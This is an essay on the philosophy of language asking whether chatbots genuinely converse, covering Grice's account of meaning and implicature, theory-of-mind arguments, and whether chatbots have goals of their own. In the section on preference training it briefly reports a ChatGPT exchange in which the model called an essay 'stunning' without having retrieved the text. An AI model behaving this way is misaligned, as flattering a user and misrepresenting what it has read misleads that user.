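# Whether genuine conversation requires interpreting intentions and having goals of one's own

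## The claim and the terms it depends on

People have exchanged typed remarks with computer programs since the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, which used simple pattern matching to turn a user's sentences into follow-up questions. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, and can keep up an exchange on almost any topic. Whether these exchanges are conversations depends on what a conversation requires, which is a question for the philosophy of language.

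On one view, a genuine conversation partner must interpret what the other party intends and have goals of its own. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) take this view in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, where they write that each party's intentions drive every turn of a dialogue. They use "intentions" to mean the goals a party wants to achieve by its utterances. By this standard, a party that fails either condition is not genuinely conversing, even if its replies are fluent.

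A short exchange shows what the conditions require. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly describes talking in June 2023 to a customised version of Claude-Instant, an early Anthropic chatbot. The program opened by asking what he had thought of the film *Tree of Life*, and he replied that he had been delighted when the credits started rolling. He had not explicitly said that he disliked the film, but the program's answers fitted that meaning.

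Did the program work out what Connolly meant, or did it only produce words that tend to follow such remarks? Did it have any reason of its own to ask about the film, given its hidden instruction to open every conversation with that question? Connolly sees a tension in such cases, because nothing in the way engineers build chatbots gives a good reason to credit them with intentions or beliefs, yet they do their part in the exchange rather well.

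The hidden instruction also raises a question about goals that come from designers. If a goal counts as a system's own only when nobody else installed it, then a chatbot whose goals all come from the company that made it cannot converse, however fluent it becomes. A critic can attack any of this argument's three premises: that conversation requires both interpreting intentions and having goals of one's own, that a goal from a designer is not the system's own, and that a chatbot's goals all come from its designers.

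### Meaning, speech acts and conversation

People can easily confuse four claims about a chatbot's reply: that the sentence has a meaning, that the chatbot means something by it, that the chatbot performs a speech act, and that a conversation takes place. One of these claims could be true without the next being true.

Sentence meaning belongs to the language and stays the same whoever utters the sentence. In English, "He has not been convicted of a crime yet", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, means that the man has no conviction so far. Many people would say that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings in this way, and Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, defend that view without crediting chatbots with minds or intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues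 instead that expressions have a standing meaning only because of speakers' intentions and other attitudes. If that is right, and chatbots have no such attitudes, their sentences are meaningless and the question of whether they can converse does not arise.

Speaker meaning is what a person means by an utterance on a particular occasion. Someone who says that a man has not been convicted *yet* often means that he is guilty of something and will be convicted. Connolly's sentence was about the credits, but he meant that he had not enjoyed the film. Philosophers call such content an implicature. The speaker conveys it without saying it, and the hearer infers it from the words and the speaker's likely reason for choosing them. A child who recites a Latin prayer without knowing Latin utters meaningful sentences, but she does not mean by them what they mean in Latin.

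A speech act is something a person does in speaking, such as asserting, asking or promising. The same words can perform different acts. "Can you open the window?", the example in *Doing Things with Words* (2025), may be a question about ability or a request for air, and the listener works out which by inferring the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Intending an act is also not enough to perform it. A stranger who walks into an office and says "You're fired" may mean it, but he has not fired anyone. Denis (2026) argues similarly in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* that a chatbot's reply in the form of a promise need not be a moral commitment, because the system may not be the kind of thing that bears responsibility for its word.

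The last term, conversation, means an exchange of turns in which each party's contribution responds to what the other meant. A speech act can occur without one, as when a neighbour leaves a note promising to return a ladder. What else conversation requires is in dispute. Connolly offers a deliberately minimal outline, in which parties take turns, share a language and make contributions that roughly make sense and relate to earlier ones. Denis requires more of the parties, who must address each other, take up and contest what was said before, and be able to change the direction of the exchange. He contrasts a book, which may change a reader's mind but stays the same when the reader objects, with a chatbot that objects to a researcher's hypothesis and reformulates the objection when the researcher pushes back. He considers the exchange with the chatbot a real conversation even if the chatbot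 intends nothing.

So there is no agreed order among the four. Denis thinks a conversation can take place even if one party has no intentions and makes no commitments, while defenders of the two conditions think it cannot. Defining conversation as responding to what the other *meant* does not settle this disagreement, because a response could fit what was meant either through interpretation or through some statistical process that produces the same result.

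### Grice's analysis of speaker meaning

The classic account of speaker meaning is the philosopher Paul Grice's article *Meaning* (1957), which begins by setting aside what he called natural meaning. If someone says that a patient's spots mean measles, they can't sensibly add that he hasn't got measles. But someone who says that three rings on a bus's bell mean the bus is full can add that the conductor has made a mistake. Grice worked out what distinguishes the bell from the spots by proposing definitions and finding counterexamples to them.

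Meaning something takes more than intending someone to believe it. If a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B, nobody would say he means by the handkerchief that B did it. Requiring that he also intend the detective to recognise his intention excludes this case, but the requirement is still too weak. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead, and presumably intends her to see that he intends it. But he has shown her that John is dead, which is different from telling her.

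Grice used two cases to argue that meaning something depends on the audience recognizing an intention. In one, a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being much too familiar with Mrs X. In the other, he draws a picture of the same scene and shows Mr X that. The photograph would arouse suspicion even if Mr X had found it by accident, so the man's intention in showing it hardly matters. The drawing gives Mr X a reason for suspicion only if he thinks the man is informing him of something and not just doodling. Grice held that the man means something by the drawing, but that the photograph means nothing in this sense.

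On Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience *by means of* the audience's recognition of that intention. Philosophers now call this a communicative intention. The effect need not be a belief. For example, a policeman means something when he stops a car by waving, but not when he stops it by standing in its way. The recognition must also give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. If someone blushed whenever he recognised that a special grunt was intended to make him blush, Grice did not think the grunt would mean anything.

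Grice's test requires the speaker to have an intention directed at someone else's mind, and the hearer to recognize that intention. The first of the two conditions, interpreting intentions, in effect requires a conversation partner to be able to do the hearer's part. The test does not require conscious planning. Grice disclaimed any wish to fill our talking lives with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he treated a conscious plan as strong but not conclusive evidence of what a speaker intends. A chatbot therefore does not fail the test merely because it rehearses nothing before it replies.

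Grice also noticed a case that fits his own analysis poorly. He was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but thought it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the Corporation, meant this by that particular change. He settled for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". The light's meaning can come from the engineers who put it up, because they know what red is for. A chatbot's replies are harder to explain this way because, as Stone and Stojnić point out, no designer decides what its particular sentences should convey, so there is no obvious person whose intentions would give them their meaning.

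### Intentions and goals

Another remark of Grice's helps to separate the two conditions. If a speaker gives someone information to get them to do something, that action is not part of what the speaker means. When a broker tells a client that a share has fallen so that the client will sell, the broker means that the share has fallen, and the sale is the broker's goal. The client might understand the meaning with or without recognizing the goal.

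Interpreting intentions and having goals don't always occur together. A court interpreter has to work out what each party means while keeping her own aims out of the exchange as far as she can. A recorded sales message serves an aim without interpreting anything.

A goal is an outcome that someone or something seeks, while an intention also involves a commitment. Stone and Stojnić draw on theories of bounded rationality, which describe how agents with limited time and attention decide what to do. On these theories, an agent that has formed an intention considers only options compatible with it, even at the risk of missing a better one. A woman who wants to see a film and also wants to finish her work has two goals. She has an intention when she settles on the film and stops weighing the alternatives. A system that selects whatever output scores best may have an objective without ever committing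 itself in this way, and Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots make such commitments.

"Having a goal" has three senses. A *pursued goal* is an outcome that a system adjusts its behaviour to bring about, wherever the goal came from. A booking program that rewords its question until the customer supplies a travel date pursues the goal of getting that date. A thermostat pursues a set temperature in the same sense, which suggests that this sense is too weak to support a theory of conversation by itself.

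An *independent goal* is a pursued goal that can differ from the partner's goals and conflict with them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, includes an example. Claude may negotiate for one person with another AI agent acting for someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. If the two agents are haggling over a price, their goals conflict, and each agent got its goal from a client.

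A *self-set goal* is one that the system itself originated or adopted. For example, a man rings his sister for a recipe, hears that she sounds low, and decides to keep her talking until she cheers up. The equivalent in a program might be a negotiating agent that began to look for a deal that would leave the two clients on good terms, though nothing in its instructions or training accounted for this. It would be hard to check that the goal didn't come from training.

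The claim that a conversation partner needs goals "of its own" could mean independent goals or self-set ones. Claude as a negotiator meets the first requirement, but it meets the second only if taking on a goal that somebody else supplied can count as adopting it.

### How a chatbot is made, and where goals enter

Goals can enter a chatbot at four points: text prediction, preference training, the operator's instructions and the user's request.

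Engineers train a language model on a very large body of text, including books, websites and transcripts of conversations. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's parameters, the numeric values that determine its output, to reduce the difference. LaMDA, an earlier Google model that Connolly uses as an illustration, had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words. To produce dialogue with such a model, developers embed it in a program that alternates its text with the user's, and they supply an opening passage that sets the scene, as in a play script. The goal in training, if it can be called a goal, is accurate prediction. But the text comes from people who were trying to persuade, console or sell, so a model can produce a sales pitch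 without having been given the goal of selling anything.

Preference training comes next. In its common form, outlined in an older Anthropic explainer, human crowdworkers choose between two outputs of the model. Developers use these choices to build a reward model that scores replies, then adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring ones. A language model can also replace the raters. Anthropic's older post *Claude’s Constitution*, which has the same title as the current constitution, describes two phases. The model first criticises and revises its own responses using written principles, then learns from feedback that an AI generates from those principles. The current constitution also plays a direct role in training. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss this process in a podcast; Askell is the constitution's main author. This stage therefore brings both the designers' written values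 and the raters' tastes into the system.

Stone and Stojnić note that reward models reflect the aggregate preferences of crowdworkers, not the attitudes of the current user. They describe sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to side with and flatter their users, as an apparent side effect of this training. Their main example is an exchange that Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, in which ChatGPT called an essay of hers "stunning" without having retrieved the text. It is arguable whether a tendency to flatter amounts to a pursued goal. If it does, the designers seem unlikely to have intended it, and the premise that a chatbot's goals all come from its designers needs some qualification.

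The operator is the company or person who builds a product on the model. Its instructions usually go into a system prompt, which the user may never see. The question about *Tree of Life* entered at this point. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service chatbot not to discuss the weather, even if a customer asks. Claude should follow this instruction as a new employee would, assuming that the airline doesn't want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays. The passenger would probably like to hear about the weather, so the operator has in effect given the chatbot a goal independent of the passenger's.

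AI developers have rules for such conflicts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns every instruction an authority level, and the model should give priority to the instruction with the higher level. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets users and developers override some defaults but not the fixed rules, and it describes the assistant as fundamentally "a tool designed to empower users and developers". People would not ordinarily describe a participant with its own goals this way.

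The last goal comes from the user's request, which the chatbot has to interpret first. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words, and a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want a new argument. A chatbot that misinterprets the user's intentions ends up pursuing a goal the user never had.

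## Arguments that a conversation partner must interpret intentions

The usual argument for the first condition is that people mean more than they say, so a partner who understood only their words would repeatedly miss what they meant. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how hearers work out what is left unsaid. He observed that people in a conversation usually recognise a common purpose, or at least an accepted direction, and expect each other to contribute what it requires at each stage. He called this expectation the cooperative principle. More specific maxims come under it: give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

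Grice saw talking as one kind of purposive behaviour and compared the maxims to what we expect of someone helping to mend a car. If you need four screws, you expect him to hand you four, not two or six. People can cooperate in this sense without sharing an ultimate goal. Two people may mend a car together although each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded.

### Working out an implicature

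A driver standing beside his car tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol." The passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver now believes that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, although the passer-by mentioned neither. On Grice's account this is an implicature, and the driver could reach it as follows:

1. He said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. He is presumably cooperating, so his remark should serve the purpose of this exchange, which is to get me some petrol.
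3. A garage that was shut or had no petrol would be no use for that purpose, and he can see that.
4. So he wouldn't have mentioned the garage unless he thought that it was, or at least might be, open and selling petrol.
5. He can expect me to work this out, and he has said nothing to stop me, such as that it closes at six.
6. So he means me to think that I can get petrol there.

The driver needs only English to understand the first line, but after that he is reasoning about why the passer-by spoke. The passer-by also had to interpret the driver's intention, since "I am out of petrol" isn't a question and he had to see that the driver wanted help.

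The same sentence conveys something different when the purpose changes. Suppose the driver is on the phone to his brother, who is trying to find him and has asked what is nearby. If the passer-by overhears and says there is a garage round the corner, he is offering a landmark and implying nothing about whether the garage is open.

This reasoning can also take the form of a probability calculation. Gvoždiak (2026), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, recommends probabilistic theories for research on language models, particularly the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener infers what a speaker has in mind by modelling how the speaker chooses words. Suppose the driver thinks the garage is as likely to be shut as open. He also thinks that a helpful passer-by would mention an open garage 80% of the time and a shut one 10% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the garage is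 open, given that the passer-by mentioned it, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

The 80% and 10% figures depend on the speaker's purpose. A passer-by who is only offering a landmark is equally likely to mention the garage whether it is open or shut, so the probability that it is open stays at 50%.

But a hearer might get to 89% without modelling the speaker, just by noticing how often the garages that people mention to stranded drivers turn out to be open. Grice required only that a hearer *could* work out an implicature, and accepted that people may grasp one intuitively. The garage example therefore shows that what a remark conveys depends on its purpose, but not that everyone who responds correctly has reasoned about that purpose.

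Another of Grice's examples is harder to handle with a record of past exchanges. Someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". This might mean that the friend is likely to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. A hearer who knows the people involved may see at once which is meant, and otherwise she may have to ask. Either way, she needs to know what this speaker had in mind, and she can't learn that from what people generally say about banks and prisons.

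If a hearer needs beliefs to understand an implicature, talking to a chatbot without beliefs may also limit what the human can convey. Connolly reads Grice as requiring the hearer to presume that the speaker is cooperating and to suppose that the speaker believes what he implies. It would follow that Connolly implied nothing when he told the chatbot he was delighted by the film's closing credits, even though its answers fitted. This result is surprising, but Grice's wording allows another reading. He wrote that the speaker "is to be presumed" to be observing the maxims or the cooperative principle, which could mean that a hearer would be entitled to presume this, whether or not this hearer does. On that reading, Connolly may have implied that he disliked the film, and the only doubt is whether the chatbot understood him.

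### Tiehen's causal argument

A chatbot might deal with most implicatures correctly and still lack any idea that the user has a mind. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, a 2026 article, argues that this is the position of all the familiar language models. His argument has four premises:

1. A system that learns only from statistical associations, with no causal assumptions to start from, cannot understand causes.
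2. Language models learn in this way.
3. Theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict behaviour from them, is a causal theory, so a system that doesn't understand causes cannot have it.
4. Performing a speech act requires an intention, or at least an objective, about somebody's mental states, and a system without theory of mind cannot have one.

He concludes that language models perform no speech acts and that their utterances have no speaker meaning.

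Tiehen takes the premise about associations from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Tiehen illustrates the distinction with church records from Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a day when the church had held prayers for it during the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts in the region tended to come before rain and also led people to pray, so prayer predicted rain without causing it.

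The records alone could not settle whether prayer brings rain, as some invented figures show. Suppose that half of all months are drought months, and that the church prays in 80% of them and in 20% of the others. Rain follows 60% of drought months and 30% of the others, whether or not anyone prays. Rain will then follow 54% of the months with prayer and 36% of the months without. If the priest decided to pray every month, rain would still follow 45% of months, the same as before. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | prayer) is 0.54 but P(rain | do(prayer)) is 0.45, where "do" marks an intervention. The records could show the same 54% and 36% if prayer did bring rain.

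So a learner needs some causal assumptions to begin with, which Pearl sums up in the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "No causes in, no causes out". He objects that standard neural networks start without such assumptions, but he doesn't rule out computers understanding causes, since programmers could build the assumptions in. Tiehen mostly assumes that Pearl is right and works out what would follow, while acknowledging that some researchers are more optimistic about what language models can learn.

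A leading theory in psychology links causes to minds by holding that people understand each other through an informal theory of what mental states do. In Tiehen's simplified example, bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. A being that had never heard of pain or anxiety could learn what they are from their places in this chain, but only if it already understood "causes".

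Tiehen sets aside a rival theory, which holds that people understand others by simulation, using their own minds as models of other people's. If that theory is right, the argument has a gap, because people who imagine themselves in someone else's position and notice what they would do may not need a theory of what causes what.

### The five parts of an assertion

To show that speech acts require theory of mind, Tiehen adapts an analysis of assertion from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. Somebody asserts that it is raining if they

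1. utter a sentence that conventionally means that it is raining,
2. with an intention
3. to cause
4. a belief in the person they are addressing,
5. through that person's recognition of the intention.

Tiehen concedes much of this without weakening his argument. He grants that a language model can utter the sentence and that the sentence has its usual meaning. He would let an "objective" replace the intention, so he doesn't have to decide whether chatbots have intentions. He would even accept a version in which the speaker aims to give the hearer a reason for a belief rather than to cause the belief. His argument depends on the last two parts. He argues that a system with no concept of belief cannot aim to produce a belief, and certainly cannot aim to do so by getting someone to recognise that aim.

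Tiehen imagines a church in Murcia that uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests on social media. The chatbot might learn to produce "Please God, make it rain" whenever a user mentions a drought, just as a human employee would. Tiehen calls it a "prayer parrot" and says it still would not be praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and act on them.

On *expressionist* views, an assertion expresses the speaker's own belief and doesn't have to be aimed at the hearer's beliefs. A toddler who shouts "Dog!" may express the belief that there is a dog without having any concept of belief. Tiehen concedes that a language model might make assertions in this sense even if the rest of his argument is right. He also allows that models might make "proto-assertions", which are like assertions but less demanding.

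His argument is about speaking, but the step about theory of mind matters just as much for listening. If a chatbot has no concept of intention, it can't interpret anyone's intentions, so it fails the first condition whichever account of assertion is correct. The claim about causes is therefore the most important part of the argument here.

### Can a language model learn about causes?

Text differs from the Murcia records because it contains causal explanations and the results of experiments, as well as descriptions of things that happened together. If the priest had tossed a coin each month to decide whether to pray, drought would have been as common in the months with prayer as in the months without, and rain would have followed about 45% of both. A learner who read a report of this experiment and only counted would correctly conclude that praying makes no difference. People get much of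 their causal knowledge from reports. For example, most people who know that smoking causes cancer have not carried out a study themselves.

Tiehen could reply that a model trained on such reports learns only how the word "causes" goes with other words. He says something similar about mental terms when he explains how language models do well on tests of theory of mind without having one. But this differs from Pearl's objection that correlations between events don't determine what causes what. It is about whether anyone can come to understand a thing from words about it. It would apply to rivers and taxes as well as to causes, and it would need a separate argument.

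The premise that language models learn only from associations also fits some stages of training better than others. It describes text prediction fairly well, because the model observes text that other people wrote and cannot affect it. In preference training, the model produces a reply and is then adjusted according to the score the reply receives. That score depends on what the model did, so it provides information about the effects of an intervention. A model that learns to program by running its own code gets something even closer to an experiment, because it can change one line, run the program again and see whether the error has gone.

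What a model could learn about minds by acting depends on the feedback it gets. Stone and Stojnić point out that a reply that scores well in preference training is not necessarily one that the audience understands or believes. A model trained on such scores could learn which phrases please people in general but very little about what the person it is talking to believes. If a model instead had to describe one of ten pictures so that its partner could pick it out, its words would change what the partner believed, and the partner's choice would show how that belief had changed.

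Even so, acting and seeing the results does not guarantee an understanding of causes. Tiehen notes that Pearl and his co-author Dana Mackenzie suggest that most non-human animals never get beyond associations, although they act on the world all the time. Tiehen says it isn't obvious that they are right. A pigeon may learn that pecking a key brings grain without understanding why. Likewise, a chatbot could learn that apologising after a complaint earns a high score, yet not represent the apology as relieving the user's annoyance.

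So Pearl's point about associations can't show that the chatbots people use have no grasp of causes, since their training includes both reports of experiments and experience of acting. But this training doesn't establish that they have a causal theory of minds. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the best evidence would come from unfamiliar cases that a learner would get wrong if it knew only which things usually occur together.

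### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

Tiehen grants that chatbots' sentences have their ordinary meanings, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires intentions that language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right about literal meaning, a hearer has to think about intentions to establish even what somebody said, not just what the person implied.

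In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's central example, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so her listeners naturally take "bat" to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because that was what Sita had in mind, even though the other interpretation was more natural and would have made her remark true.

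Pronouns raise the same difficulty. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" probably means that Maya was wearing the glasses. But if Sita needs glasses to see that far, Sita is more likely to be the one wearing them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intention can settle whom "she" and "her" refer to. On their view, if a language model produced these sentences without any intention, there would be no fact about what the sentences meant.

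They extend this to words that don't seem ambiguous. A sound or a mark has no meaning in itself, and the conventions that give it one differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention determines which kind of English is in use. They don't think intention is enough, though. Sita can't use the sentence to talk about a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her.

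Grice made a modest version of this point. To know fully what someone has said by "He is in the grip of a vice", you need to know who "he" is and whether the speaker means a bad habit or a tool. But Grice did not conclude that the sentence would be meaningless if no speaker intended either meaning.

Stone and Stojnić reply that words carry their conventional meanings whatever the speaker intends. If someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae," the sentence is false and would count as a wrong answer in a quiz. This is because "rats" keeps its usual meaning even though the speaker never intended to use the word.

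They also describe a doctor who points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He is thinking of Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch has stopped. The nurse gives Jane the medication at the wrong time. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, so his words meant something different from what he had in mind.

On their account, a string of letters is a particular word because of the process that produced it, so shapes that wind and waves happen to leave in the sand aren't English sentences, even if they look like them. When people speak, a largely automatic process selects a word from a mental store, and that word's history of use connects it to its meaning. They think a language model does something comparable. "Racket" can mean a noise or a piece of sports equipment, and training gives the model different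 internal representations for uses near "din" and uses near "tennis". A chatbot can produce real sentences of English in the same way that a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

This account can also explain the example of Sita. She selected the word for the animal, so her sentence was about an animal, and the explanation doesn't need to mention her intention. The slip about rats is a better test because the word selected and the word intended are different, and it supports Stone and Stojnić. But the person who says "rats" does intend to speak English and to tell somebody something. The example therefore shows that a word can have its meaning without an intention to use *that word*, but not that it can have a meaning without any background intentions.

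Stone and Stojnić have more direct evidence for pronouns. Hearers judge that something has gone wrong in "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." They take "her" to refer to Reagan, and they still feel that the speaker has made a mistake after he explains that he meant Thatcher. If hearers were simply looking for the person the speaker most likely had in mind, they would choose Thatcher without trouble. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a rule of English matches the pronoun to whoever occupied the same position in the previous clause.

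Rules of this kind still leave hearers with choices. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz poked Phil if the poke was a response to the tickling, and she poked Stanley if the sentence is a comparison of two things that happened to him. Stone and Stojnić treat the sentence as ambiguous between these structures, each of which determines who "him" refers to. Hearers have to decide which structure the sentence has, and it is hard to see how they would do that without considering what the speaker was trying to say.

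### What convention leaves open

Stone and Stojnić draw a conclusion about the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" when Claude produces it. They say explicitly that they are not asking whether Claude itself means anything by it. A conversation, in the sense used here, requires each party to respond to what the other meant, and a sentence can be meaningful without anyone doing that.

The nurse who gave Jane the medication responded correctly to the doctor's words, but not to what he meant. To respond to what he meant, for example by saying, "Do you mean Mary? She's moved to another room," she would have had to think about which patient he had in mind.

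Stone and Stojnić imagine three systems that produce exactly the same dialogue. In one, hidden human workers or a very fast demon write every reply. Another mindlessly stitches together passages from a collection of texts. The third is a present-day chatbot. Stone and Stojnić count the words as equally meaningful in all three, which is a strength of their account if the aim is to criticise what a chatbot has told someone. But it also means that the meaningfulness of a reply cannot show whether anything interpreted the user. The hidden workers did, the stitching program did not, and whether the chatbot did is in dispute.

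### Communication as the sharing of commitments

Bart Geurts, a philosopher of language, denies that communication is mainly about conveying intentions. In *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, a reply to Geurts, Harris (2019) contrasts the intentionalist view that performing a speech act is acting with a communicative intention with Geurts's view that it is undertaking a social commitment. On Geurts's account, speakers commit themselves to their hearers to act on what they said, so that people can coordinate their actions.

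In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Barney tells Betty, "I'll feed the cat," which lets her go away for the weekend. If the cat goes hungry, she has grounds for complaint against Barney, and it would be no defence for him to say that he never intended to feed it. The encyclopedia describes Barney as both expressing an intention and undertaking a commitment, so both may matter. Geurts claims that the commitment matters more.

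The same idea applies to the garage. If the driver finds it shut, he can complain that the passer-by should have told him, and "I only said there was one" would be a poor answer. The passer-by's reply made him answerable for the garage being of some use. The driver still has to consider what the remark was for to know this, but he can work out what to hold the passer-by to without forming a view about what the man was thinking.

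Theories based on commitments are attractive partly because they seem to require less of young children. Rakoczy and Behne (2019), in *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, describe a puzzle for theories like Grice's. Those theories appear to require thoughts about other people's thoughts about one's own thoughts, even for basic conversation, yet young children start to communicate though they don't seem capable of such thoughts. Some philosophers raise a similar objection based on autistic speakers.

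On this account, a conversation partner would have to keep track of what each party is committed to, act accordingly, and answer for it when it doesn't. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" but can't send reminders would fall short, however well it interpreted the request. One that recorded its promises and could carry them out would do better.

It is less clear that a chatbot can *owe* anybody anything. Denis had the same doubt about chatbots' promises. If an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she can claim a refund, she will pursue the airline. The airline may then be the one committed, with the chatbot speaking for it much as a clerk would. But a clerk can also be blamed for misleading her, and nobody has settled what would make a chatbot answerable in that way.

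### Communication by convention

Following a convention may still seem to require intentions. Stone and Stojnić note that on the standard theory, due to the philosopher David Lewis, taking part in a convention involves intentional coordination with others. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gives a less demanding account, in which a convention is a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent. "It's raining" stays in use because speakers often want others to know that it is raining, and hearers often benefit from believing them.

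On Millikan's view, a hearer doesn't normally think about the speaker's mind. Someone who hears that it is raining comes to believe it, much as she would if she looked out of the window. She wonders what the speaker intended when something goes wrong, for instance if the remark is plainly false or makes no sense in the context. A conversation partner would therefore need to respond to words in the ways that have kept them in use, and interpret intentions only as a backup. How often it would need the backup is unclear, because "There is a garage round the corner" is normally used to let people know about a garage, and the driver wanted to know about petrol.

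Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argue that convention explains much of what Grice attributed to inference. For example, "Can you please open the window?" sounds natural, but "Are you able to please open the window?" sounds odd. If hearers worked out the request from a literal question about ability, both sentences should accept "please" equally well. It seems more likely that English has a convention of using "can you" to make requests.

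This reduces how much a hearer has to interpret, but not to zero. As Connolly points out, Lepore and Stone still hold that a speaker's intentions link an utterance to the relevant conventions. A physiotherapist who asks a patient with an injured shoulder, "Can you open the window?", may be asking about his shoulder rather than requesting that he open the window. The patient needs to know both conventions and which one she is using. Stone and Stojnić remove intentions from the explanation of linguistic meaning altogether, but they don't claim that a hearer can ignore a speaker's intentions.

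Another proposal, which Gvoždiak attributes to Reto Gubelmann, is that the meaning of an utterance depends on a community's rules for correct and incorrect use rather than on intentions. The text people write reflects these rules, so a language model could in principle learn them. A conversation partner would then have to use words as the community does, and presumably accept correction when it makes a mistake.

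Accounts based on convention or on norms of use work best for remarks that follow an established pattern. They explain much less when someone hears that a friend who works at a bank hasn't been to prison yet. No rule of English determines whether the speaker is insulting the friend or the friend's colleagues, and a partner that knew only the rules would have to ask what the speaker meant.

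## Arguments that a conversation partner must have goals of its own

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that a partner could keep a dialogue going if it understood exactly what somebody meant but wanted nothing from the exchange. On their account, people talk to achieve things, such as persuading, guiding, berating or enjoying company. In their example, Mary speaks to fulfil some intention and chooses words that Jack will understand and find persuasive. Jack interprets them in light of his own intentions and experience, and his reply may change what Mary wants. If she is trying to buy his car and he mentions that the brakes are failing, she may next try to persuade him not to drive it.

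A passenger reading on a train has no goal for a conversation before a stranger starts one by asking about cricket. Landgrebe and Smith reply in a note that only the person who speaks first needs an intention at the outset, and that the other forms one very quickly on hearing the question, even if it is only to refuse to talk. This makes the case consistent with their claim that a conversation partner must have goals, but it also makes the claim hard to test on people, since whatever the passenger does next, including turning a page, could count as carrying out an intention.

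On this account, people also rely on their intentions to choose among the huge number of interpretations and replies that almost any utterance allows. When the other person falls silent, for example, he may have finished, may want a break, or may be engaged in a battle of wills. Landgrebe and Smith think that reacting well takes a lifetime's experience and an intention to achieve something, such as making peace or winning the battle, and they say that machines have neither.

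### Whether a machine could conduct a dialogue

Landgrebe and Smith conclude from this that no machine could fully master human dialogue, though they accept that machines can do useful work in narrow settings such as routine customer letters. They argue that a computer can only do what somebody can model mathematically, and that no known kind of model fits a dialogue. They add that dialogues vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine, and that the words alone leave out much of what a listener needs.

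Their technical argument is that dialogues lack the Markov property, which many models of processes in time assume. A process has this property if the probability of its next state depends only on its present state. In their example, Mary says something in the seventh round that Jack has to connect with the third. It also reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, so his answer makes sense to him but surprises her.

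The link to the third round is a minor obstacle. If the "present state" includes the whole transcript so far, the next turn can depend on any part of it, and language models do take earlier turns as input. Jack's private memory is a harder problem because no transcript contains it, but Mary doesn't have it either. She couldn't have predicted his answer, but she can still ask what made him think of that.

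In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies to a longer version of the argument in the 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. He separates the claim that nobody currently knows how to model systems as complex as the brain from the claim that nobody ever could. He says the book's argument depends on the second claim but supports only the first. The book cites Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This is an example of mathematical impossibility, but the book offers no comparable proof about dialogue. Instead, it appeals to eminent physicists who ruled out the revolution in mathematics needed to model such complex systems. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

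He also asks why a machine would need to predict a conversation accurately to take part in one. People miss puns and say the wrong thing in emergencies. A partial model of language might be enough for a machine to converse imperfectly, as people do.

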